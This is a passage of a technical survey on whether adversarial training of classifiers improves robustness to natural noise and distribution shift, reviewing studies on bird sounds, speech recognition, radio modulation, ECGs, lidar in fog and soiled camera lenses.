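The clearest test of natural distribution shift in sound uses bird recordings. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, René Heinrich and colleagues trained networks on focal recordings, in which someone points a microphone at one bird and usually captures it clearly. They tested the networks on soundscapes, recorded by unattended microphones that pick up wind, distant calls and several species at once. All the data came from BirdSet, a public benchmark.

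The experiments used two models, ConvNeXt and AudioProtoPNet. ConvNeXt is the convolutional design from the image surveys. AudioProtoPNet has the same main body but classifies a sound by its similarity to learned examples, called prototypes, which help experts see why the model chose a species.

The attacks changed the log-Mel spectrogram in one step, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. One version, the output attack, raised the classification loss. The other, the embedding attack, changed the network's internal representation as much as possible. In both cases, training minimised a combined loss:

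$$\min_{\theta}\max_{v}\ \mathbb{E}\left[L\big(f_{\theta+v}(x),y\big)+\frac{1}{\lambda}L\big(f_{\theta+v}(x+\delta),f_{\theta+v}(x)\big)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second penalises the network f for producing different outputs for a clean spectrogram x and its attacked copy, and λ controls the strength of the penalty. The small change v to the weights θ is also adversarial, and is meant to produce a network whose loss stays low when its weights change slightly.

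The measure is class mean average precision. For each species, average precision measures how near the top the clips containing that bird come when all clips are ranked by the network's confidence that it is present. A perfect score is 1. The final score is the mean over species, so a rare bird counts as much as a common one. The first column gives BirdSet's codes for the seven soundscape sets.

| Soundscape set | ConvNeXt, ordinary | ConvNeXt, embedding attacks | ConvNeXt, output attacks | AudioProtoPNet, ordinary | AudioProtoPNet, embedding attacks | AudioProtoPNet, output attacks |
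|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PER | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| NES | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| UHH | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| HSN | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| NBP | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| SSW | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| SNE | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

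Training on output attacks raised the mean from 0.38 to 0.41 for ConvNeXt and to 0.42 for AudioProtoPNet. Ordinary training used the same data augmentation, so adversarial training gave a benefit beyond that of augmentation. The training data contained no soundscapes, which makes this a fairer test of transfer than Aurora-4 or CHiME-4.

Heinrich and colleagues highlight PER, a set with heavy background noise and overlapping calls, where precision rose by 24% for ConvNeXt and 28% for AudioProtoPNet. In absolute terms, precision rose at least as much on SSW, by 0.07 for both networks. Precision on NBP hardly changed, perhaps because it was already high at 0.68. A high starting point can't explain why UHH gained nothing from output attacks, since it was as difficult as PER under ordinary training.

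They also estimated how far each soundscape set differed from its training data, using the representations of a separate bird-sound model. Sets with a larger shift tended to gain more. The rank correlation was 0.75 for embedding attacks but 0.43 for output attacks, which had produced the larger gains. With seven sets, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so neither figure is strong evidence.

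The radius mattered less than in the image experiments. Heinrich and colleagues chose it using an eighth soundscape set, where AudioProtoPNet scored 0.49 after ordinary training and 0.59 after training on output attacks, whether the radius was 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. This 0.10 gain was more than twice the average gain on the seven test sets, so this set alone would have given too high an estimate of the benefit.

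Both networks remained easy to attack. Heinrich and colleagues tested them with ten-step output attacks and scored their robustness from 0 (the attack destroys performance) to 1 (the attack does no harm). At a radius of 0.01, training on output attacks raised the score from 0.02 to 0.10 for ConvNeXt and from 0.03 to 0.15 for AudioProtoPNet. At 0.05, half the radius used in training, every network scored below 0.01. These low scores may be due to the known failure of one-step training.

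The networks did better against embedding attacks after training on output attacks than after ordinary training. At a radius of 0.05, AudioProtoPNet scored 0.56 rather than 0.02, and ConvNeXt scored 0.27 rather than 0.03.

The gain on soundscapes therefore did not depend on strong resistance to attacks. This is good for people who only want to monitor birds, but it makes the cause of the gain less certain. The attacks may have worked mainly as unusual data augmentation. The consistency penalty or the changes to the weights could also have helped without any attack on the input. In the image experiments, a consistency penalty made a large difference to AugMix, which uses only random changes. The bird study's main comparison did not include a version with random perturbations and the same penalty, which would have shown how much the attacks contributed.

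### Attacks on noise-robust recognisers

Other researchers have tested the reverse link, asking whether recognisers that cope with noise also resist attacks. If training on noise made attacks harder, that would suggest the two kinds of robustness have something in common. But if it didn't, that would not rule out transfer from adversarial training to noise, because an attacker can easily find errors that are too rare for random noise to trigger.

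Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, trained four speech recognisers on 100 hours of audiobooks. They trained each one without augmentation, with small speed changes, and with speed changes plus background noise and echo. They then attacked each version with 300 recordings, trying to make it output a sentence they had chosen, and counted an attack as successful only if every word matched. The table compares training without augmentation to training with speed changes, noise and echo.

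| Recogniser | Word error rate in noise, no augmentation | Word error rate in noise, full augmentation | Attack success, no augmentation | Attack success, full augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence 1 | 19.5% | 11.5% | 88.3% | 74.0% |
| Sequence-to-sequence 2 | 21.1% | 14.4% | 98.3% | 96.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 5.4% | 5.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Transformer | 19.9% | 18.9% | 100% | 100% |

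Noise training made attacks harder only for the two recognisers whose performance in noise had improved a lot. The attacks that succeeded against them also had to be louder, by about 2.7 and 3.4 decibels (roughly 1.4 and 1.5 times the amplitude). This supports a weak link between robustness to noise and robustness to attack, but not the paper's broader conclusion that noise augmentation improved resistance to attack in every case.

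Among the recognisers, the one based on wav2vec 2.0 made by far the fewest errors in noise, yet every attack on it succeeded. When its training data was altered only in speed, attackers needed perturbations about 4.5 decibels louder, but training on the full mixture with noise and echo made almost no difference. Pizzi and colleagues suggest that the variety and amount of training data may explain some of the gains, in which case noise may not be the important factor.

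*There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) compared Whisper, which tolerates noise because it was trained on a huge and varied collection of speech, with a recogniser trained only on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks. The white noise, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels, had 10,000 times the power of the attack, at 40 decibels. The last three columns of the table give word error rates.

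| Recogniser | Parameters (millions) | Clean | White noise at 0 dB | Attack at 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech-trained | 165 | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% |
| Whisper tiny, English | 39 | 3.4% | 89.6% | 87.8% |
| Whisper small, English | 244 | 1.9% | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Whisper small, multilingual | 244 | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% |
| Whisper large, multilingual | 1,550 | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% |

The two small Whisper models made far fewer errors in noise than the LibriSpeech-trained recogniser, but did only slightly better under attack. The test used just 75 recordings, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Whisper's varied training data clearly improved robustness to noise much more than robustness to attack.

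Among the Whisper models, larger ones made fewer errors both in noise and under attack, and the models ranked in the same order on both tests. But larger models are better recognisers in general, so this does not show that tolerance of noise caused resistance to attacks. The LibriSpeech-trained recogniser and the smallest English Whisper model performed almost equally badly in noise, yet their error rates under attack differed by 25 points.

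For the largest model, the attack did about as much damage as white noise with a hundred times the amplitude. The proofs for flat decision boundaries predict a ratio of about √d, or 126 for one second of speech (d = 16,000 values). The comparison is rough because a recogniser makes many decisions in sequence, but it shows how Whisper can handle noise unusually well and still be vulnerable to a perturbation that people can barely hear.

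Tolerance of noise can still help security. Olivier and Raj tried randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to a recording before recognition to partly mask the attack. For the multilingual base version of Whisper, this reduced the error rate under the 40-decibel attack from 80.4% to 21.4%, but raised the error rate on clean speech from 3.4% to 9.6%, because even a noise-tolerant recogniser makes more mistakes on noisy recordings.

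## Experiments with radio signals and medical measurements

Adversarial training has done worse on radio signals than on images or sound. In the main experiments, on recognising how a signal was encoded, it lowered accuracy on ordinary noisy signals by 8 to 30 points. Few studies have tested it on medical measurements. In one experiment on heart recordings, it helped against random noise, but two other methods helped more.

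### Modulation recognition and sources of interference

A radio transmitter sends data by varying a carrier wave, and the scheme it uses is called modulation. Many digital schemes send a series of symbols, each with a particular amplitude and phase. Engineers plot the permitted symbols as points on a constellation diagram, whose axes are the in-phase and quadrature components. BPSK has two points, QPSK has four, and 16-QAM has sixteen in a square grid. In modulation recognition, a receiver works out an unknown scheme from the signal. This is useful for managing shared frequencies and for eavesdropping.

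Sahay, Brinton and Love (2021), in *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks*, write the received signal as

$$r=\sqrt{\rho}\,H_t\,s+H_a\,\delta+n$$

where s is the transmitted signal, ρ is the signal-to-noise ratio and n is the receiver's own random noise. H_t is channel distortion, such as fading and small frequency mismatches between the two radios. The attacker's signal δ reaches the receiver through a separate channel, H_a.

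Accidental interference from a second transmitter would enter the equation in the same place as δ, but it counts as natural noise. An ordinary jammer is deliberate, but it relies on much more power than an adversarial signal needs, so the model receives something like loud noise.

Researchers often limit an attack by its signal-to-perturbation ratio. If this ratio is 20 decibels and the signal-to-noise ratio is 10 decibels, the signal has 100 times the power of the perturbation and 10 times the power of the noise. The perturbation therefore has a tenth of the noise's power, or 10 decibels less. *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025) gives the general rule that the perturbation-to-signal ratio equals the perturbation-to-noise ratio divided by the signal-to-noise ratio.

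Even such weak perturbations can greatly reduce accuracy. In *On the benefits of robust models in modulation recognition*, Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021) trained a network on simulated signals with random noise at 20 decibels, and it recognised all sixteen modulations perfectly. When they added an attack with the same power as the noise, accuracy fell to 4.8%. On a public dataset, random noise needed about 28 decibels more energy than an attack, or about 25 times the amplitude, to cause a similar loss. Each signal in that dataset consists of 256 numbers, so the proofs for flat decision boundaries predict an amplitude ratio of roughly 16.

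### Accuracy with and without adversarial training

In *SafeAMC* (2021), the same researchers adversarially trained two networks on RML2018.01a, a public dataset with 24 modulations and signal-to-noise ratios from −20 to 30 decibels. They used projected gradient descent with an ℓ∞ limit set relative to each signal's strength. A lower signal-to-perturbation ratio means a stronger attack.

| Network | Training | No attack | Attack at 25 dB | Attack at 20 dB | Attack at 15 dB |
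|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VT_CNN2_BF (simpler) | Ordinary | 45.2% | 9.9% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| VT_CNN2_BF (simpler) | Adversarial, 20 dB | 37.2% | 29.2% | 25.1% | 13.7% |
| VT_CNN2_BF (simpler) | Adversarial, 15 dB | 32.4% | 30.4% | 27.8% | 21.4% |
| ResNet | Ordinary | 60.8% | 24.6% | 17.7% | 10.6% |
| ResNet | Adversarial, 20 dB | 36.1% | 34.2% | 32.5% | 28.6% |
| ResNet | Adversarial, 15 dB | 31.2% | 30.5% | 30.0% | 28.1% |

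The "No attack" column shows how the models handle natural noise, because those signals still contain all the noise and distortion in the dataset. In that column, ResNet lost 24.7 points with the weaker training attack and 29.6 with the stronger one. These figures pool all the signal-to-noise ratios, so ResNet could have improved at some noise levels, but only if larger losses at other levels outweighed the gain.

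One likely reason is that the ordinary network is a stronger baseline here than in most image experiments. Its training signals contain receiver noise at many strengths, so ordinary training on this dataset is a form of noise augmentation. The noise is stronger than the 20-decibel perturbation across four fifths of the range of signal-to-noise ratios.

Another reason is that an attack can change the correct answer. In a separate test on an older dataset, the losses on unattacked signals were largest for two pairs of modulations. One pair was 16-QAM and 64-QAM, which the adversarially trained network could no longer tell apart. At equal power, the points of 64-QAM are about half as far apart as those of 16-QAM, so a smaller perturbation can blur them. Maroto and colleagues suspect that the perturbation was strong enough to turn one scheme into the other, which would make the training label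 wrong.

The other pair was AM-DSB and WBFM, two analogue schemes. This result is weak evidence because one class in the dataset is faulty and contains only noise. *SafeAMC* identifies that class as AM-DSB, while the researchers' other 2021 paper identifies it as AM-SSB.

The gains were on attacked signals, where the ordinary network tended to confuse modulations with similar constellations, such as BPSK with PAM4, which has four points in a line. *SafeAMC* does not name any modulation that became easier to recognise without an attack.

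### Comparison with a maximum-likelihood receiver

Modulation recognition has a mathematical solution if the receiver knows the channel. For Gaussian noise of variance σ², the likelihood of a modulation M with permitted points s₁, s₂ and so on is, up to a constant,

$$\mathcal{L}_M=\prod_{t}\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{j}\exp\left(-\frac{|r_t-s_j|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where r_t is the t-th received symbol and |M| is the number of points. A modulation scores highly when the received symbols lie close to its points. If all modulations are equally common, choosing the one with the highest likelihood gives the fewest errors.

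To fool this receiver into choosing BPSK, an attacker would move every symbol towards the nearest BPSK point. Maroto and colleagues checked whether attacks on their networks did the same. Attacks on an ordinary network moved the symbols in seemingly random directions. On an adversarially trained network, an attack of the same strength moved the symbols of a QPSK signal further towards the BPSK points, but the network still did not mistake the signal for BPSK. When the signal was already BPSK, the attack reduced the spread in the quadrature component but not in the in-phase component.

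They concluded that robust networks learn features closer to those of the maximum-likelihood receiver, and expected such features to transfer better to new channels. However, the published diagrams cover only two signals and one network design. A network closer to the best possible receiver should also be more accurate in Gaussian noise, but the researchers found the opposite in their next study.

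In *Maximum Likelihood Distillation for Robust Modulation Classification*, Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2022) replaced hard training labels with probabilities calculated from a likelihood formula. A hard label identifies a signal as 16-QAM even when noise has made it indistinguishable from 64-QAM, whereas the formula can divide the probability between the two. The formula requires knowledge of the channel, which the researchers had because they simulated the signals. The trained network does not need that knowledge.

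They trained a ResNet on twenty modulations at signal-to-noise ratios from −6 to 18 decibels. The table shows accuracy without an attack. "Fading" means the data also include Rayleigh channels, where the signal arrives only by scattered paths, and Rician channels, where it also takes a direct one.

| Simulated conditions | Ordinary, hard labels | Ordinary, probabilities | Adversarial, hard labels | Adversarial, probabilities |
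|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 85.9% | 86.6% | 57.4% | 67.0% |
| Gaussian noise, varied transmitter settings | 85.8% | 86.6% | 59.6% | 66.3% |
| Gaussian noise and fading | 78.3% | 78.4% | 50.7% | 54.1% |

In Gaussian noise, removing training signals whose most likely modulation differed from the true one raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 57.4% to 64.5%, so misleading labels explain part of the accuracy lost to adversarial training. Even with probabilities as labels, the adversarially trained network was almost 20 points less accurate than the ordinary one. Under attack, however, adversarial training raised accuracy with hard labels from 19.5% to 54.7%. These results combine all the noise levels.

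### Channels absent from training

Neither study tested interference or channels that were missing from training. *SafeAMC* left fading channels to future work, and the 2022 study included them in both training and testing.

Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test, in *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*. They trained networks on an older simulated dataset and tested them on RML2018.01a, which has more difficult channel conditions, using the seven modulations that both datasets share. The error rate was 79.6% after ordinary training and 66.0% after adversarial training, while random guessing would give 85.7%. A version trained across many combinations of attack and attacked model had the lowest error rate, at 53.6%. But every test signal carried an attack, so the gain may come entirely from resistance to attacks. Repeating the test without attacks would show whether adversarial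 training also helps with the more difficult channel conditions.

*A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that most adversarially trained modulation recognisers generalise poorly even to attack types not used in their training.

Training on random noise also has limits. In *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* (2019), a network trained only at a signal-to-noise ratio of −20 decibels could not recognise even much cleaner signals. Networks trained at 0 or 10 decibels resisted small adversarial perturbations better than those trained on cleaner signals. In this case, training on noise helped protect against adversarial perturbations, which is the reverse of the transfer claim. Speech recognisers trained with noise gave similar results.

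Some radio papers use "adversarial training" to mean domain-adversarial training. *Deep Domain-Adversarial Adaptation for Automatic Modulation Classification under Channel Variability* (2025) reports gains of up to 14.9 points for some modulations when moving between simulated Rayleigh and Rician channels. This method computes no attacks, so the result is not evidence about whether training against attacks also protects against natural noise.

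### Transmitter identification and radar

Small manufacturing differences give each radio transmitter a slightly different signal, which a network can use to identify the device. A change of location or receiver can hide these differences. There appear to be no published tests of whether training on adversarial perturbations helps with such changes.

In *Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) improved identification on Wi-Fi recordings after a change of receiver, but they too used domain-adversarial training. In *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting*, Yuan and Sahay (2025) note that adversarial training in earlier work increased resistance to attacks but reduced accuracy on clean signals.

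A method based on the physics of the transmitter has worked well outside the laboratory. In *Robustness and Security Enhancement of Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification in Time-Varying Channels*, Yang, Camtepe and colleagues (2024) had small LoRa radios send the same opening symbols at high and low power. Dividing one spectrum by the other cancels the channel's effect, if the channel has not changed between the two transmissions, and leaves the distortion from the device's amplifier. With some retraining on recordings from the site, this method improved average identification accuracy by 33.3% indoors and 34.5% outdoors.

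There also seem to be no published results on how adversarially trained radar networks handle interference from other radars, which would be a natural test of the transfer claim. The nearest work concerns micro-Doppler signatures, the frequency patterns that moving limbs or drone rotors leave in an echo. *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification* (2024) compares six training settings on prediction stability and vulnerability to attack. *A Novel Micro-Doppler Coherence Loss for Deep Learning Radar Applications* (2024) does test added white noise, and accuracy at one noise level rose from 48% to 61%, but the gain came from a special loss function, without any attacks in training.

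Synthetic-aperture radar builds images from echoes collected by a moving antenna. These images contain speckle, a grainy pattern that appears when echoes from objects too small to resolve interfere with each other. *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (2026) still describes speckle as a fundamental obstacle to recognising targets. Speckle multiplies the brightness of the scene, so taking the logarithm of the brightness turns it into added noise.

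Some evidence suggests that training with random noise helps with radar images. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) reports that simulated radar images have weaker background speckle than measured ones, and that earlier researchers improved accuracy on measured images by adding Gaussian noise to the simulated training images. There is no comparable result for adversarial training. *A Tunable Despeckling Neural Network Stabilized via Diffusion Equation* (2024) includes an adversarially trained network, but that network's task is to remove speckle, so it was trained on speckle.

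### Random noise and worst-case training in image reconstruction

Software often has to reconstruct a medical image from a scanner's measurements. The measurement is y = Ax + z, where x is the image, A describes the scanner and z is random noise. The task is called denoising if A leaves the image unchanged and deconvolution if A blurs it. In accelerated magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), A keeps only some of the image's spatial frequencies, which shortens the scan.

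Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, compared adversarial training with jittering, their term for noise augmentation with Gaussian noise. For a simple denoising problem, they proved that the two methods can give the same result. In that problem, the signals vary in only some of the possible directions. The best linear denoiser removes everything in the other directions and multiplies the rest by

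$$\alpha=\frac{C-\varepsilon\sqrt{CS/(C+S-\varepsilon^2)}}{C+S}$$

where C is the energy of the signal, S is the energy of the noise in the signal's directions and ε is the perturbation radius in the ℓ2 norm.

For example, when C = 1, S = 0.04 and ε = 0.2, ordinary training gives α = 0.962 and worst-case training gives α = 0.923, so the denoiser shrinks its output a little more with worst-case training. Adding random noise with an energy of 0.043 in the signal's directions also gives α = 0.923.

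In the same model, worst-case training helps only slightly with natural noise, and only when the noise is stronger than the original. At the original noise level, the worst-case denoiser's average error is 4% higher than the ordinary one's. Its error becomes lower than the ordinary denoiser's once the noise energy is about one and a half times the original, but it is only about 2% lower even when the energy doubles. Jittering provides exactly the same benefit.

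The equivalence does not hold for other tasks. For example, a blur weakens fine detail more than coarse detail, so the reconstruction has to amplify some parts of the measurement more than others. Jittering with a single noise strength cannot reproduce the best correction for every part, but the difference was small in simulations of such a linear problem.

Krainovic and colleagues then trained neural networks on photographs and knee MRI scans. For denoising photographs, jittering was as robust to attacks as adversarial training and had a lower average error without an attack. For deconvolution and MRI, jittering was more robust than ordinary training but less robust than adversarial training. Jittering also needed far less computation than adversarial training.

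These experiments measured errors under worst-case perturbations. They show where random noise can replace adversarial training as a defence, but not which method works better against a natural problem such as a patient moving in the scanner.

### Electrocardiograms

In *Enhance CNN Robustness Against Noises for Classification of 12-Lead ECG*, Ma and Liang (2020) tested how networks that classify ECGs handle both attacks and random noise. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Their dataset had 6,877 recordings in nine categories, including normal rhythm and several disorders. They scaled every signal to lie between −1 and 1 and kept 450 recordings for testing.

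The researchers compared adversarial training with two penalties on the network's sensitivity to its input. Jacobian regularisation penalises large changes in the output for small changes in the input. Noise-to-signal regularisation limits how much a small disturbance can change the correct class's score, relative to that score. The table shows accuracy under 100-step attacks with the stated ℓ∞ radius.

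| Training | No attack | Attack at 0.01 | Attack at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, radius 0.005 | 84% | 50% | 1% |
| Adversarial, radius 0.01 | 83% | 64% | 7% |
| Adversarial, radius 0.05 | 73% | 57% | 40% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 80% | 68% | 30% |
| Noise-to-signal regularisation | 83% | 67% | 15% |

Ma and Liang also tested the networks with uniform white noise. They report that adversarial training improved on ordinary training, which counts as transfer because neither used white noise. But both regularisation penalties did better. With noise-to-signal regularisation, accuracy hardly changed until the noise reached an amplitude of 0.2, and with Jacobian regularisation it was still above 70% at 0.6. The adversarially trained networks lost accuracy much sooner. The study did not train a network on random noise, so it is unclear whether noise augmentation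 would have matched the penalties.

The small test set also limits the evidence, since a gain of 3 points on unattacked recordings, as with a radius of 0.01, amounts to only about 14 patients. The penalties did not save computation. Noise-to-signal regularisation took about as long per pass through the data as adversarial training, and Jacobian regularisation took twice as long.

White noise is also a poor model of real ECG noise. *Investigating the Generalizability of ECG Noise Detection Across Diverse Data Sources* (2025) lists slow baseline drift, power-line interference, muscle activity and movement as sources of noise. Standard filters can remove baseline drift, power-line interference and mild muscle noise. Noise from movement and strong muscle activity remains, and it can hide the sharp peaks that mark each heartbeat.

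Realistic tests are possible because a public database contains recorded noise from moving electrodes. *Enhancing ECG Classification Robustness with Lightweight Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Filters* (2025) mixes this noise into clinical recordings, but uses them to test filters that detect unusable signals. There seems to be no published comparison of ordinary, noise-augmented and adversarially trained classifiers on such recordings.

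Other ways of building a classifier can also make it tolerate noise. *Benchmarking the Impact of Noise on Deep Learning-based Classification of Atrial Fibrillation* (2023) tested a network trained on two million ECGs, which remained accurate on recordings that experts had labelled as noisy, although only six of those recordings had electrode problems. *TRACE* (2026) describes a network trained without attacks or added noise. On two of three patient collections, it outperformed every other model trained the same way, both when Gaussian noise was added and when some electrode signals were missing.

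## Tests on weather-affected and dirty sensors and on physical robots

A few studies have tried adversarial training on sensor data recorded in bad weather, or on machines that act on sensor data. On laser scans recorded in real fog, it helped when combined with other measures, but models trained with it alone were worse at detecting cars and cyclists than models trained the ordinary way. On a mobile robot and in simulated driving, it mostly made performance worse. Three papers that provide data on dirty camera lenses did not test adversarial training.

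### Laser scans in fog

A lidar scanner sends out laser pulses in all directions and times their reflections. Each reflection becomes a point with a position and an intensity, and together the points form a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings.

Fog weakens the light on its way to an object and back. If an object at distance R₀ returns a signal of power P in clear air, the power in fog is

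$$P_{\text{fog}}=e^{-2\alpha R_0}\,P$$

where α grows with the density of the fog. With α at 0.03 per metre, an object 10 metres away returns 55% of its clear-weather signal, and one 50 metres away returns only 5%. In a fog-chamber test that Zhang and colleagues describe, with visibility down to 17 metres, lidar could detect a person only from 13 metres, and then with very few points.

Fog also reflects some of the light back, most strongly near the scanner. When this reflection is stronger than the one from the object, the scanner records a false point in the fog. The strength of the fog's reflection does not depend on the object's distance, so the false points all land at about the same distance from the car and form a ring around it.

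Batten and Lomuscio (2025), in *Improving Weather-based OOD Generalisation in Lidar-based Object Detection Models via Adversarial Training*, used this ring to prepare scans for adversarial training. They trained PointRCNN, a network that separates objects from background, proposes a box around each object and then refines the boxes. The training data were 3,469 clear-weather scans from a public collection, Seeing Through Fog. The test data were 1,847 other clear scans and 1,732 scans recorded in real fog. Training on a scan works like this:

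1. Score every point by dividing its intensity by the exponential of its distance, so that faint and distant points score lowest.
2. Move the lowest-scoring points straight towards the scanner, to the distance where its outgoing beam and its receiver's field of view first fully overlap. Add some random variation and give the moved points the average intensity of the scan.
3. Attack the result by shifting all the points, including those that did not move, so as to raise the loss of the network's first stage.
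4. Update the network on the attacked scan, using the original labels.

The first two steps imitate fog, so a gain from the whole procedure can't be credited to adversarial training alone. The attack can change each coordinate by at most 0.1%, so a point 20 metres ahead and 2 metres to the side can move at most 2 centimetres forwards or backwards and 2 millimetres sideways, while the fog-like step can move it by many metres. Batten and Lomuscio also tried attacking the intensities, but leaving them unchanged worked best.

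They compared their method with a detailed physical simulation of fog that other researchers published in 2021. The table shows average precision, from 0 to 100, for objects in the benchmark's easy category.

| Training scans | Cars, clear | Cars, fog | Cyclists, clear | Cyclists, fog | Pedestrians, clear | Pedestrians, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (ordinary training) | 68.9 | 39.5 | 44.2 | 21.0 | 35.4 | 19.5 |
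| Simulated fog | 29.5 | 32.3 | 16.6 | 10.1 | 5.6 | 10.6 |
| Fog-like step only | 69.7 | 35.7 | 37.2 | 16.6 | 27.2 | 18.2 |
| Attack only | 66.9 | 33.4 | 40.7 | 15.0 | 38.8 | 17.6 |
| Fog-like step and attack | 66.0 | 35.7 | 43.8 | 24.8 | 33.3 | 27.5 |
| Clear, plus simulated fog | 71.9 | 43.1 | 35.1 | 18.9 | 25.8 | 26.2 |
| Clear, plus fog-like step and attack | 72.2 | 45.0 | 39.6 | 19.9 | 33.3 | 32.4 |

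Training on both clear and attacked scans raised the fog score from 39.5 to 45.0 for cars and from 19.5 to 32.4 for pedestrians, but lowered it from 21.0 to 19.9 for cyclists. These scores were higher than those from training on clear scans and simulated fog, by 1.9 points for cars, 6.2 for pedestrians and 1.0 for cyclists.

The "attack only" row is the closest to a test of transfer, because nothing in that training imitated fog. This network scored about 6 points below the ordinarily trained one for both cars and cyclists. For pedestrians, it scored 2 points lower on easy cases but about 9 points higher on medium and hard ones. Strangely, it did much better on medium pedestrian cases (26.4) than on easy ones (17.6), and Batten and Lomuscio report no repeated runs that would show how much these scores vary by chance.

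Adding the attack to the fog-like step did seem to help. It raised the fog score by 8.2 points for cyclists and 9.3 for pedestrians but made no difference for cars. Shifting the points at random by the same small amounts might have worked as well, but the study did not test this.

It is also unclear how much the attack contributed to the best results for cars and pedestrians. Those networks also trained on clear scans, and no run combined clear scans with the fog-like step alone. For cars, adding clear scans to the networks' training raised the fog score by 9.3 points, and adding them to training on simulated fog raised it by 10.8, so much of the benefit may come from mixing clear and altered scans.

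For cyclists, the clear scans lowered the fog score from 24.8 to 19.9. Batten and Lomuscio suspect that the two kinds of training conflict. When they trained on attacked scans first and clear ones afterwards, performance dropped suddenly at the switch and recovered gradually, so the order and length of training may also matter.

Other weather changes scans differently. Zhang and colleagues show scans in which swirling snow leaves gaps in front of and behind the car. Neither the fog-like step nor a shift of 0.1% would prepare a network for those gaps.

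### Mud and water on the camera lens

Dirt on a lens can block the view completely, and it usually stays in the same part of the picture from one frame to the next, while rain and snow keep changing. *SoilingNet* (Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes opaque soiling, which makes it impossible to tell what is behind it, from transparent soiling, which blurs or distorts the view but lets the colours of the scene through. The same substance can cause either kind, and even water was quite often opaque in the paper's recordings.

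In the covering formula, (1 − m)x + ms, m is 1 for opaque mud, so nothing of the scene x is left to recover. If m is 0.6, the picture keeps 40% of the scene's contrast, and adversarial training might teach a network to use that contrast better.

The SoilingNet collection contains 76,448 pictures, made by taking every tenth frame of short videos from cameras on cars. Annotators outlined the dirt by hand. Of the 45,868 training pictures, 22,015 are clean, 11,704 have only opaque soiling, 4,623 have only transparent soiling and 7,526 have both. Because the labels describe the dirt, researchers can use them to train a dirt detector, but not to test whether a network still recognises a pedestrian next to the dirt.

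In *Let's Get Dirty*, Uřičář and colleagues made that kind of test possible by adding artificial mud to 10,000 labelled pictures. Training on the soiled pictures recovered much of the lost performance but lowered the score on clean pictures from 56.6% to 52.1%. They repeated the experiment on Cityscapes, a standard set of street scenes, where training on soiled pictures raised the score on soiled pictures from 26.6% to 38.0%, almost exactly what the ordinary network scored on clean ones.

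Some of this recovery was guesswork, because the network was trained to use the surroundings to fill in what the mud hid. This training was possible because the mud was artificial, so the researchers knew what was behind it. Such guessing is reasonable for a road surface, which probably continues behind the mud, but much less so for a pedestrian. Uřičář and colleagues warn that these guesses are less reliable than predictions from a clean picture.

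Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Occluded nuScenes*, extended this approach to several sensors. They started from nuScenes, a public set of recordings from a car with six cameras, five radars and a lidar scanner, and added artificial faults:

- **Cameras:** patches of dirt, blur from water, scratches, and haze in the shape of real soiling from the WoodScape pictures.
- **Radar:** one of the five sensors switched off, points missing at random, or points displaced at random with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 2 metres.
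- **Lidar:** points missing from one side of the car, from a chosen range of angles, or at random.

The camera faults vary greatly in strength. Kumar and colleagues measured them with structural similarity, an index that is 1 for identical pictures. The heaviest dirt lowered the index by 0.88, the heaviest water blur by 0.45, and the haze by only 0.07. The haze's outlines come from real soiling, but it blurs the picture inside them instead of covering it, so it provides little evidence about opaque mud.

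Random loss of lidar points is meant to represent fog and heavy rain, but it gives every point the same chance of disappearing. Real fog mainly removes distant points and adds false ones close to the scanner. A network could therefore handle random loss well and still fail on the foggy scans that Batten and Lomuscio used.

Kumar and colleagues tested three existing models on the altered data. Scores fell from 47.4 to 34.3 for a model that marks vehicles in a view from above, from 70.9 to 60.1 for one that draws a map of the surroundings, and from 56.6 to 48.6 for an object detector. The published scores do not separate the effects of the different faults.

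None of *SoilingNet*, *Let's Get Dirty* and *Occluded nuScenes* reports results for an adversarially trained network. The labelled pictures would allow such a test. Ideally, it would report results for opaque and semi-transparent dirt separately, because an overall average could hide a gain where some of the scene still shows through.

### Detecting dirt, cleaning the lens and using other sensors

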